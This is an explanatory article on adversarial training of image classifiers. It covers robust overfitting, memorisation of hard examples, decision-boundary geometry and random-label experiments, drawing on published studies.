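# Memorisation of adversarial training examples and the growth of decision-boundary complexity over training

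## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and the memorisation hypothesis

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each of a fixed list of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone who knows the network can often make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples in place of the original pictures. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) still call this the most effective empirical defence. After some point in training, however, the network keeps improving on altered versions of its training pictures while getting worse on altered versions of new ones. One explanation is that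 the network is by then memorising its most difficult training pictures by bending the border between its classes around them, and that these bends worsen its predictions for other pictures.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attacker may concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The customary ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that each colour value may move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The set of inputs within the budget of a picture is called its ball, although under ℓ∞ its shape is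 a cube.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points in that space at which the two highest class scores are equal. For classes *i* and *j*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write it as the set where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$, with $f_i$ the network's score for class *i*. If the network classifies a picture correctly, an adversarial example for it exists exactly when the boundary cuts through its ball. A network can therefore fail under attack in two ways, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate in an identity:

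$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here the robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of pictures the network gets wrong under the worst allowed change. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share it gets wrong with no attack, and the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right with no attack although the decision boundary lies within ε. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. In practice, researchers measure it against a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower the figure.

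### The two training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make a loss small on the training set. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem. For a training set of *n* pictures their objective is

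$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the *i*-th training picture, $y_i$ its label, $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$ its ball, $x_i'$ any point in that ball, $f_\theta$ the network and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack: find the point in the ball on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is the training: change θ so that even this point has a low loss.

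Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value so that the loss rises. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Without it, ten steps of 2/255, a common choice, could move a value by 20/255, which would take it outside the ball. The procedure may miss the point of highest loss, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures, the final losses clustered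 tightly, with no extreme outliers.

Training with this objective is called PGD-AT. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. After PGD-AT, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

The other standard method, TRADES, comes from Zhang and colleagues. It fits the labels on clean pictures only, and adds a penalty for any change of prediction within the ball:

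$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \cdot \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{D}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and β is the weight of the penalty (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). PGD again approximates the maximum, but it now starts slightly away from the clean picture, because the divergence and its slope are both zero at the picture itself. Raising β tends to increase robust accuracy and reduce clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

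At a perturbed point, PGD-AT trains the network to predict the label, whereas TRADES trains it to match its own prediction on the clean image and uses the label only in the first term of its loss. The two methods behave similarly on correct labels, but only TRADES can fit random labels.

### The late decline

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) at ε = 8/255, and cut the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It widens the robust generalisation gap, the difference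 between robust accuracy on training data and on test data.

Clean test error, however, fell from 13.9% at the best point to 13.4% at the end. If PGD is taken as the worst case, the identity of Zhang and colleagues gives a boundary error of about 29% at the best point and 38% at the end. The whole loss therefore falls on images that the network still classifies correctly when they are unperturbed. By the end, the boundary had come within 8/255 of roughly nine more test images in every hundred.

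The effect appeared on several datasets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model at a budget of 4/255, and error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though the last figure fluctuated a good deal. With an ℓ2 budget, the rise on CIFAR-10 was milder, from 28.4% to 31.1%. The training method made little difference. Error rose from 45.0% to 50.6% with TRADES and from 53.7% to 59.8% with a low-compute variant that uses a one-step attack. Lee and Chung found the same peak and decline in standard PGD-AT in 2026.

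Because the trouble began right after a learning-rate cut, the schedule was an obvious suspect. Rice and colleagues tried five on a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18:

- the original schedule with two sharp cuts;
- a staircase of small cuts over 500 epochs;
- a straight-line descent from 0.1 to 0.01;
- a cosine curve down to zero;
- a cyclic schedule that climbs to 0.2 and comes back down.

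Robust overfitting appeared under every learning rate schedule. The smoother schedules smoothed the error curve, but their best error was worse than with the sharp cut. Using a lower rate after the cut improved the best error slightly, from 46.7% to 46.0%, but overfitting still followed. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate, overfitting began before any cut. This suggests that a low learning rate, rather than the sudden drop, allows overfitting to begin.

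Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting. Some training images are held back, the robust error on them is measured during training, and the network is kept from the epoch where that error was lowest. With 1,000 images held back, Rice and colleagues obtained 46.9% robust test error on the smaller network, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) chosen using the test set. They then tuned each of the usual remedies for overfitting and trained to convergence with it.

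| Remedy (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each picture) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra pictures labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

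Rice and colleagues also report a final error of 51.4% for the ℓ2 penalty in an appendix, but the 8.8-point gap listed beside it is consistent with the 55.2%. With either figure, no remedy had a lower final error than early stopping achieved. Strong penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but the network then performed poorly on both. Combining a remedy with early stopping reduced the error by a few tenths of a point at most, except when the remedy was adding half a million images with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. This reduced the error to 40.2% at the best checkpoint. In that run the test error varied by almost ten points between epochs without a clear upward trend, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

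Early stopping also changed how the methods compared. The 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES, which had seemed a clear advance on PGD-AT, depended on a checkpoint from soon after the first learning-rate cut. With the same early stopping, architecture and attack, PGD-AT reached 42.3%.

### Why it surprised people, and what memorisation means

People who train ordinary networks had learnt not to worry about overfitting. They commonly used a network far larger than the data seemed to warrant and trained it for as long as possible, since test performance usually kept improving even after the network had fitted every training image. Part of this pattern is known as double descent, in which test error falls, rises for a while, and then falls again as networks grow. Longer training also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so by analogy it should have helped too.

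Rice and colleagues tested the analogy with double descent by varying the width of their network. Wider networks did better, as double descent would suggest. Doubling the usual width lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. But at every width, the final network was clearly worse than its own best checkpoint. Extra training therefore had the opposite effect to extra width, though the two might seem interchangeable.

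It is tempting to say that the adversarially trained network memorises its training set and the ordinary one does not. That is wrong about the ordinary one, and to see why one needs a definition that separates memorising from fitting. A network fits a picture if it classifies it correctly after training. Vitaly Feldman's definition, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), asks in addition what would have happened without that picture. For the *i*-th picture of a training set *S*, the memorisation score is a difference between two probabilities:

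$$m_i = p_i(S) - p_i(S_{-i})$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the training set without picture *i*, and $p_i(T)$ is the chance that a network gives picture *i* its correct label after training on the set *T*. The chance comes from the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose networks that trained on a certain picture get it right in 95 runs out of 100. If networks that never saw it also manage 95, the score is 0: they fit the picture, but they learnt how from the others. If those networks manage only 10, the score is 0.85, and the network has memorised the label. Robust memorisation is the same idea with a stricter event, namely that the network gives the right label on every point in the picture's ball.

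Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that measuring such scores directly on a set of 50,000 pictures would take millions of training runs. They instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% portions of the data and compared, for each picture, the networks that had seen it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Many were unusual but genuine members of their class, and memorising one helped the networks classify similar pictures in the test set. In ordinary training, then, memorisation is widespread and on balance useful. Anyone who attributes robust overfitting to memorisation therefore has to explain what the adversarial perturbations change.

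### The hypothesis in three links

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to explain robust overfitting through memorisation. Dong and colleagues argue that "one-hot" training labels, which put all the probability on one class, are too confident for some perturbed images. Some images naturally lie near the boundary with another class, and the labels for their worst-case perturbed versions should be less certain. In their account, the network memorises the confident labels for these images late in training, and its robustness on new images drops.

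They offer two observations in support of the hypothesis. Robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation budget was small enough. Two networks with different random initialisations also largely agreed on which training images had a high adversarial loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be an identical ordering). Both observations are consistent with the hypothesis, but they are also consistent with other explanations. Almost any account in which larger perturbations make the task harder would predict the first. The second shows that difficulty depends largely on the data, but it doesn't establish whether fitting the difficult images causes robust overfitting.

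This argument does not depend on the shape of the boundary, which other work addresses. Mądry and colleagues drew a picture in which a straight line separates a handful of points but only a curved one separates the squares around them, and Dong and colleagues drew a similar picture for random labels. Both pictures are illustrations rather than measurements. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) explicitly state that training on hard examples curves the boundary and that this curvature lowers robustness. The memorisation hypothesis links these claims about the boundary to the argument above.

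1. Late in adversarial training, the network memorises perturbed training points.
2. To do so, it makes its decision boundary more complex.
3. The added complexity lowers robust accuracy on new data.

The first link is safest when stated loosely. Averaged over a training set, the memorisation score is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, so a widening robust generalisation gap nearly amounts to more robust memorisation. But the hypothesis also requires the memorisation to be concentrated on hard examples, those that models learn late or with high average error over training, and to happen when test accuracy starts to fall. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, report that timing. The link would fail if the network memorised easy and hard examples to a similar degree.

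The second can fail even if the first holds. In 3,072 dimensions, a network may have room to enclose the ball around a hard-to-fit picture by shifting its boundary, with little extra bending. Whether the second holds also depends on how complexity is measured. One measure is curvature, or how sharply the boundary bends at a point. Another is the number of flat segments that make up the boundary in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones. The two measures need not rise together. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter than ordinary training does, which counts against the expectation that robust networks have more crooked boundaries. However, they compared two kinds of finished network, while the hypothesis concerns how one adversarially trained network changes during training. Its boundary could stay flatter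 than an ordinarily trained network's throughout and still grow more bent after epoch 100.

The third link is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the other two hold. The new bends might sit close around the memorised pictures, where few test pictures fall. Or the boundary might move towards the test pictures without bending, which would also raise the boundary error. Ramesh and colleagues' evidence on the boundary itself comes from 1,200 points in a plane, where a network trained on all of them learned a visibly more tangled boundary than one trained on the 720 easiest. They also found on CIFAR-10 that leaving out hard pictures makes a network more robust on the easy ones, but those networks were trained in the ordinary way, not adversarially.

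## Why separating perturbed points can require a more bent boundary

Adversarial training needs a boundary that separates the balls of allowed perturbations around training points of different classes. This is harder than separating only the points, as ordinary training requires, because a boundary can pass between two points and still cut through the balls around them. In the picture by Mądry and colleagues, the straight line that separates the points cuts through several of the squares around them, which are their ℓ∞ balls. Only a curved boundary passes between the squares without touching any.

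Three points are enough to work out how much bending this takes. Put class A at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and class B at (0, 0.4), and measure the budget in the ℓ2 norm, so that the balls are discs. The horizontal line at height 0.2 leaves a gap of 0.2 on either side, and no other straight line leaves more. A line with both A points on one side has the whole segment between them on that side too, and B is only 0.4 away from that segment. Straight lines therefore work up to ε = 0.2 and no further. Discs of opposite classes, however, touch only when ε reaches half the distance from B to either A point:

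$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.54$$

Between 0.2 and 0.54 a classifier can be robust on all three points, but only if its boundary bends.

The simplest bent boundary is a V with B inside it and one A point outside each arm. Suppose each arm rises at an angle θ from the horizontal. Measured at right angles to an arm, B and the A point beyond it are $\sin\theta + 0.4\cos\theta$ apart. Two radii have to fit into that gap, so the condition is

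$$\sin\theta + 0.4\cos\theta \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon$$

The boundary turns through 2θ at the tip of the V. The smallest turn that satisfies the condition grows with the budget:

| ε | Smallest turn |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0° |
| 0.3 | 24° |
| 0.4 | 52° |
| 0.5 | 93° |
| 0.5385 (discs touch) | 136° |

At a perturbation budget slightly above 0.2, the boundary needs only a slight bend, and the required bend grows fastest just before the discs meet. If squares replace the discs, a straight line can still separate them up to a budget of 0.2, and the squares touch at 0.5.

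When the discs touch, every point of the V is equally far from B and from the nearer A point. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls the set of such points the decision axis and shows that it is the most robust boundary possible. It is a straight line in simple cases, such as two equal circles side by side. Its shape also depends on the norm. Between two concentric spheres, the ℓ2 axis is the sphere halfway between them. Most of the ℓ∞ axis approaches the inner sphere as the number of dimensions *d* grows, so an ℓ2 attacker can cross it with a step about √d times shorter than the ℓ2 axis would require. A boundary shaped to resist one kind of attack may therefore bend in the wrong places for another.

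Mądry and colleagues reasoned that robust networks must be larger because they need a more complicated boundary. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD learned to give every picture the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the adversarial examples. These results are consistent with this reasoning, but the evidence is indirect because training a small network may get stuck even if some setting of its parameters would be robust.

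### A simple accurate rule and a complex robust one

A single bend is enough in the three-point example, but *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that the difference in complexity between an accurate classifier and a robust one can be far larger.

In Nakkiran's first construction, each input has *n* coordinates, all +1 or −1, and each agrees with the label (also +1 or −1) with probability 0.51. The sign of the coordinates' sum predicts the label very accurately when *n* is large. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is on average 2,000 from zero on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier fails in this way on at least a fixed share of inputs, however large *n* is. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before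 adding is enough to prevent this, because it undoes any change smaller than 1.

Written as a program, the second classifier needs one more step than the linear classifier, but its boundary is far more complex. The boundary is a staircase that follows the planes where single coordinates change sign. With only 101 coordinates, it has about 10³¹ flat pieces, compared with one for the linear classifier.

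Because rounding is such an easy fix, Nakkiran gives a second construction in which nothing similar works. It has four steps.

1. Draw a string *z* of *n* random bits.
2. Set the label to *g(z)*, where *g* is a function so irregular that no reasonably fast program can predict its value much better than by guessing. A function chosen at random will usually do.
3. Give the classifier the input $x = (\varepsilon\, g(z),\, z)$, which consists of the bits and one extra coordinate that is 0 for one class and ε for the other.
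4. Let the attacker change every coordinate by up to ε, with ε below 0.5, so that no bit can move halfway from 0 to 1.

A classifier that uses only the extra coordinate classifies every unperturbed input correctly, and its boundary is a flat plane. But the attacker can set that coordinate to the same value for both classes, and the classifier then has to compute *g* from the bits. Nakkiran shows that any classifier whose running time stays within a bound exponential in *n* then does hardly better than chance. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because it can round the bits and look up the answer in a table of all $2^n$ strings. For *n* = 30, the table has about a billion entries. These strings are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube with random labels. About eight billion of the cube's edges join corners of opposite classes, and the robust boundary has to cross every one.

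The construction proves that robustness can require vastly more complexity than accuracy, even when a perfect robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show that this is true for photographs. Nakkiran thinks a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests as a more realistic case a function that is merely too hard for networks of a given size. The theorem also covers only which classifiers exist, so it leaves open which ones training finds, and when.

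Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, start from almost the same construction and look for the same properties in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reaches about 85% test accuracy. The remaining directions resemble the extra coordinate because they predict the class well but a small perturbation can erase them. When they instead removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary training still gave 86% test accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust test accuracy.

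So real images also have a counterpart to the fragile shortcut, but the irregular function behind it is harder to find. Prach and Lampert attribute this to a lack of data, because networks built for robustness could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly and failed only on new images. Each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed accuracy by about 5%.

Recent theory supports the general claim that robustness needs a rich set of classifiers to choose from. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that if complexity is unlimited, a robust classifier's decision regions need to differ from those of the most accurate classifier by a distance of at most order ε, or order √ε when the most accurate classifier's regions are less regular. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a related law that classifiers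 need more parameters to make stable predictions than to fit the data alone. Neither result gives the shape of a particular network's boundary.

### A threshold for real images

In the three-point example, the boundary had to bend when the budget was too large for a straight line to work but too small for the balls to touch. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that real images meet the second condition. Except for a handful of noisy examples, images of different classes in four datasets were separated by three to seven times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so balls of different classes don't touch and a robust classifier exists.

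The first condition is harder to check, because nobody knows what shape an accurate boundary has in 3,072 dimensions. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, avoid this problem by considering one image at a time and working out when a flat boundary around it would stop working. They measure complexity by the number of flat segments. The derivation, in the ℓ2 norm, is as follows.

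1. Take a picture *x′* and one other class. Find the *d* pictures of that class nearest to *x′*, where *d* is the number of values in a picture. Together with *x′* this makes *d* + 1 points, and in *d* dimensions a flat boundary can divide that many points in any way, unless they happen to line up. Before any perturbation, then, a flat boundary separates *x′* from these neighbours.
2. Form the convex hull of the neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
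3. Find the point of the hull nearest to *x′*, called the projection *x̄′*. Its distance from *x′* is

$$r' = \min_{w}\Big\| x' - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i \Big\|_2 \quad\text{with } w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

4. Compare *r′* with half of *r*, the distance from *x′* to its single nearest neighbour in the other class. If *r′* is smaller, a perturbation can carry *x′* onto the hull while the budget is still too small for opposite balls to touch. A robust classifier then has to give *x̄′* the class of *x′* and the surrounding neighbours their own class. No flat boundary can do that.

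In the three-point example, let *x′* be B. The hull is the segment between the two A points, the projection is (0, 0), and *r′* is 0.4. Half the distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.54, which is more than *r′*, so the boundary must bend. *r′* is a cautious threshold because it allows for a perturbation of *x′* alone, whereas adversarial training also puts balls around the neighbours. A flat boundary then fails at half of *r′*, the 0.2 found earlier.

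For a whole dataset, *R* is the smallest *r* and *R*\* the smallest *r′*. No opposite balls touch at a budget below 0.5*R*. A pair consisting of a picture and another class is locally critical if its *r′* is below its own 0.5*r*, and globally critical if its *r′* is below 0.5*R*. Kienitz and colleagues computed these quantities for four training sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | 0.5*R* | *R*\* | Locally critical pairs | Globally critical pairs |
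|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 | 0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 | 811 | 0 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 | 132,061 | 2,501 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 | 26,608 | 132 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, *R*\* is well below 0.5*R*, so some pictures, though a minority, require a local bend at budgets that a robust classifier could still withstand. Of CIFAR-10's 450,000 pairs, 5.9% are locally critical and 0.03% are globally critical. The 132 globally critical pairs involve pictures from only five classes: airplane, bird, deer, frog and ship. For the birds and ships, over 40% of the neighbours behind the projections are airplanes, which Kienitz and colleagues attribute to shared blue or grey backgrounds.

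Despite their figures, the two simpler datasets may still need boundaries that bend. On MNIST, the picture with the smallest *r′* is 1.654 from the hull and at least 2.398 from any picture of another class. With balls on both sides, a flat boundary fails at a radius of 0.83, before the balls touch at 1.2 or more.

A minimum over a whole dataset can depend on a single picture, which makes the SVHN result fragile. Elsewhere in the paper, Kienitz and colleagues give different figures, with *R*\* as 0.525 and 0.5*R* as 1.003. They mention removing two mislabelled pictures in one place and three in another, which may explain why the figures differ. *R*\* is below 0.5*R* in both sets.

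The choice of *d* neighbours matters more. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, so the 3,072 nearest ones make up over 60% of the class, and their hull is hardly local. When Kienitz and colleagues used only the two nearest neighbours, in the supplement to their paper, *R*\* rose to 2.313 and every critical pair disappeared. They reject that version because a smaller hull can miss closer points, and they are right that adding neighbours can only bring the hull nearer. But with 3,072 neighbours, the bends their threshold requires lie around points that may be averages of a great many photographs. The number of dimensions had less effect. When they resized the pictures to between 26 and 34 pixels across, *R*\* stayed between 0.44 and 0.58, always below 0.5*R*.

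It is also unclear whether the usual budget of 8/255 reaches the threshold, because that budget is in the ℓ∞ norm. Counting each pixel as one value, Kienitz and colleagues calculate that changing 340 of the 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.578. An attacker can therefore make a long enough change, but reaching the hull requires a change in one particular direction, which may alter some pixels by more than 8/255.

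### Thirteen robust networks and their retrained twins

Kienitz and colleagues next looked for such bends in trained networks. They took thirteen published CIFAR-10 networks known for their robustness, most of them adversarially trained, and made a non-robust counterpart of each by retraining its architecture from scratch on the original images. For each of the 132 globally critical projections, they recorded whether a network gave *x̄′* the same class as *x′*.

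In all thirteen pairs, the robust network kept the class for more of the projections than its twin did. The averages were 83% and 54%, and the difference ranged from 8 to 44 points. For the network of Rice and colleagues and its twin, the figures were 92% and 54%. On the 26,608 locally critical projections, the averages were 55% and 33%. The robust networks were also usually less confident, which is appropriate for images that lie between classes.

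Kienitz and colleagues conclude from this that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. The inference is valid only if the network also classifies the neighbours correctly. A network that gives *x̄′* the class of *x′* and every neighbour its own class must have a bend in its boundary between them. If it gets some of the neighbours wrong, a flat boundary in a different position may produce the same classifications. Robust networks do get many training pictures wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* by Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) reports that accuracy on clean training pictures fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 86.03% with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Kienitz and colleagues' comparison covers the projections but not the neighbours, so some of the difference between robust and non-robust networks may come from a boundary that has moved without bending.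 The non-robust twins also kept the class in about half of the cases, so by the same criterion their boundaries bend too.

### Whether local bends add up

Even if the boundary must bend around one picture, it need not become more complex as a whole. Kienitz and colleagues explicitly assume that it does, based on evidence that networks tend to join all examples of a class into one connected region and so would not simply memorise a projection as an isolated spot. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) contains a stronger conjecture, that training tends to place every pair of training examples with the same label in the same region.

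Adding a fourth point to the earlier example, a second B point at (0, −0.5), shows how the assumption can fail. The segment between the two B points now crosses the segment between the two A points, so no straight line can separate the classes even without perturbations. Any accurate boundary needs at least two pieces. The vertical lines at −0.5 and 0.5 meet this minimum without bending, and they are robust up to a budget of 0.5. Yet the local test flags the B point at (0, 0.4), with the same *r′* of 0.4 against 0.54. It detects a bend that the boundary as a whole does not need, because separating the unperturbed points already requires the extra piece. The boundary between photographs of cats and dogs is surely not flat even without perturbations, so this error could be common. Kienitz and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible, because a perturbation too small to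 require a local bend may still complicate the boundary elsewhere.

A local bend may also add little complexity to the boundary. In the plane, two straight pieces are enough to separate a point on the segment between two neighbours from both of them. Two flat pieces are also enough in 3,072 dimensions, because one can cut off all the neighbours but one and the other can cut off the last. Separating the projection therefore takes one more flat piece than before, however many neighbours surround it.

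A boundary that looks more complex is not necessarily harder to learn. In a simplified version of an example from Sanyal and colleagues, class A occupies the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on in the plane, and class B the points (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A slanted line separates the classes but passes about 0.35 from every point. A classifier that finds the nearest whole-number point and checks whether its coordinates add up to an even or an odd number has a chequerboard boundary and is robust to perturbations of up to 0.5. Yet its family of classifiers is slightly simpler than the family of straight lines as measured by VC dimension, a standard measure of how many points a family can label in every possible way.

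Measurements of trained networks also do not establish that adversarial training makes the boundary more complex. Paiton and colleagues found lower curvature after adversarial training, and *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) reports fewer boundary pieces for adversarially trained networks on two toy datasets.

A further difficulty with the argument from *R*\* is that it depends on what the projections depict. If *x̄′* still belongs to the class of *x′*, a correct classifier needs the bend. If it belongs to the other class, or to none, training at that budget gives it a wrong label. When Kienitz and colleagues looked at the critical CIFAR-10 projections, most were strongly blurred versions of the original picture with no recognisable object, as one would expect of averages. They therefore also read *R*\* as an upper limit on the budget, beyond which adversarial training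 adds wrong labels to the training data. Sanyal and colleagues link such label noise to adversarial vulnerability.

To test this reading, Kienitz and colleagues added the 26,608 locally critical projections to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained an ordinary network without attacks. When each projection carried the label of *x′*, as in adversarial training, the network still fitted the original training images, but its test accuracy fell. When each carried the label of its neighbours instead, test accuracy rose. On SVHN, both labellings lowered test accuracy. Adding only the 132 globally critical projections to the full CIFAR-10 set made no measurable difference. In much smaller training sets, increasing the share of these 132 projections reduced clean test accuracy but raised accuracy under a one-step attack.

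These results are evidence that a good robust classifier does not need the bends and that some of them are memorised. No correct rule would keep the label of *x′* all the way to a blurred average of other pictures, and whether a network can fit such a labelling depends on how much it can memorise.

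## Capacity of networks to memorise adversarial examples

If every label in a training set is drawn at random, the pictures carry no information about their labels. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them picture by picture, so its training accuracy measures memorisation alone. With ten classes, a network that never trained on a picture predicts its random label about one time in ten, so a picture that a network trained on and fits scores about 0.9 on Feldman's scale.

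Ordinary training can easily fit random labels. Adversarial training on random labels is harder because the network must assign each image's label to every allowed perturbation of that image. Dong et al. (2022) tested this by training a 28-layer Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and TRADES at ε = 8/255, using a ten-step PGD attack for both training and evaluation. On true labels, both methods reached almost 100% training accuracy, with and without the attack. On random labels, TRADES reached 99.8% accuracy on clean training images and 99.6% under attack, while PGD-AT failed to converge.

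The network is therefore large enough to memorise 50,000 perturbed pictures. The random-label figures come from the ten-step attack alone, and a stronger attack would probably lower them somewhat. On test pictures with true labels, AutoAttack, a combination of stronger attacks, reduced a smaller TRADES network's accuracy from 53.3% to 48.9%. A drop of that size in random-label accuracy would not change the conclusion.

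On new pictures, the random-label network scored 9.8% without an attack, which is chance level, and 0.15% with one, so the attack overturned 98% of its correct answers. With true labels, the figures were 77.5% and 37.5%, so the attack overturned about half of the correct answers. The random-label network kept its labels fixed around nearly all its training pictures, but its boundary lay within 8/255 of nearly every new picture it got right. The third link of the memorisation hypothesis would predict this in an extreme case. But the result is only weak evidence about networks trained on true labels, because random labels do nothing to keep the boundary away from new pictures.

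The two methods also differed in this way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and under an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, TRADES could still fit random labels with a budget of 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came near 100% robust training accuracy, even on true labels.

### Why PGD-AT fails on random labels

A lack of capacity cannot explain PGD-AT's failure to converge, because TRADES succeeded with the same network. Dong and colleagues also tried two larger networks, a weaker one-step attack, three optimisers, two learning rates and two schedules, but PGD-AT failed every time. It converged only when they reduced the perturbation budget to 1/255, and still failed at 2/255 and above.

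They attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Write $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ for the PGD-AT loss on one picture, which is the highest loss in the picture's ball, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the loss on the clean picture. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ by at most *K* times that distance. Then for any two settings of the parameters,

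$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta_2)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\|_2 + 2\varepsilon K$$

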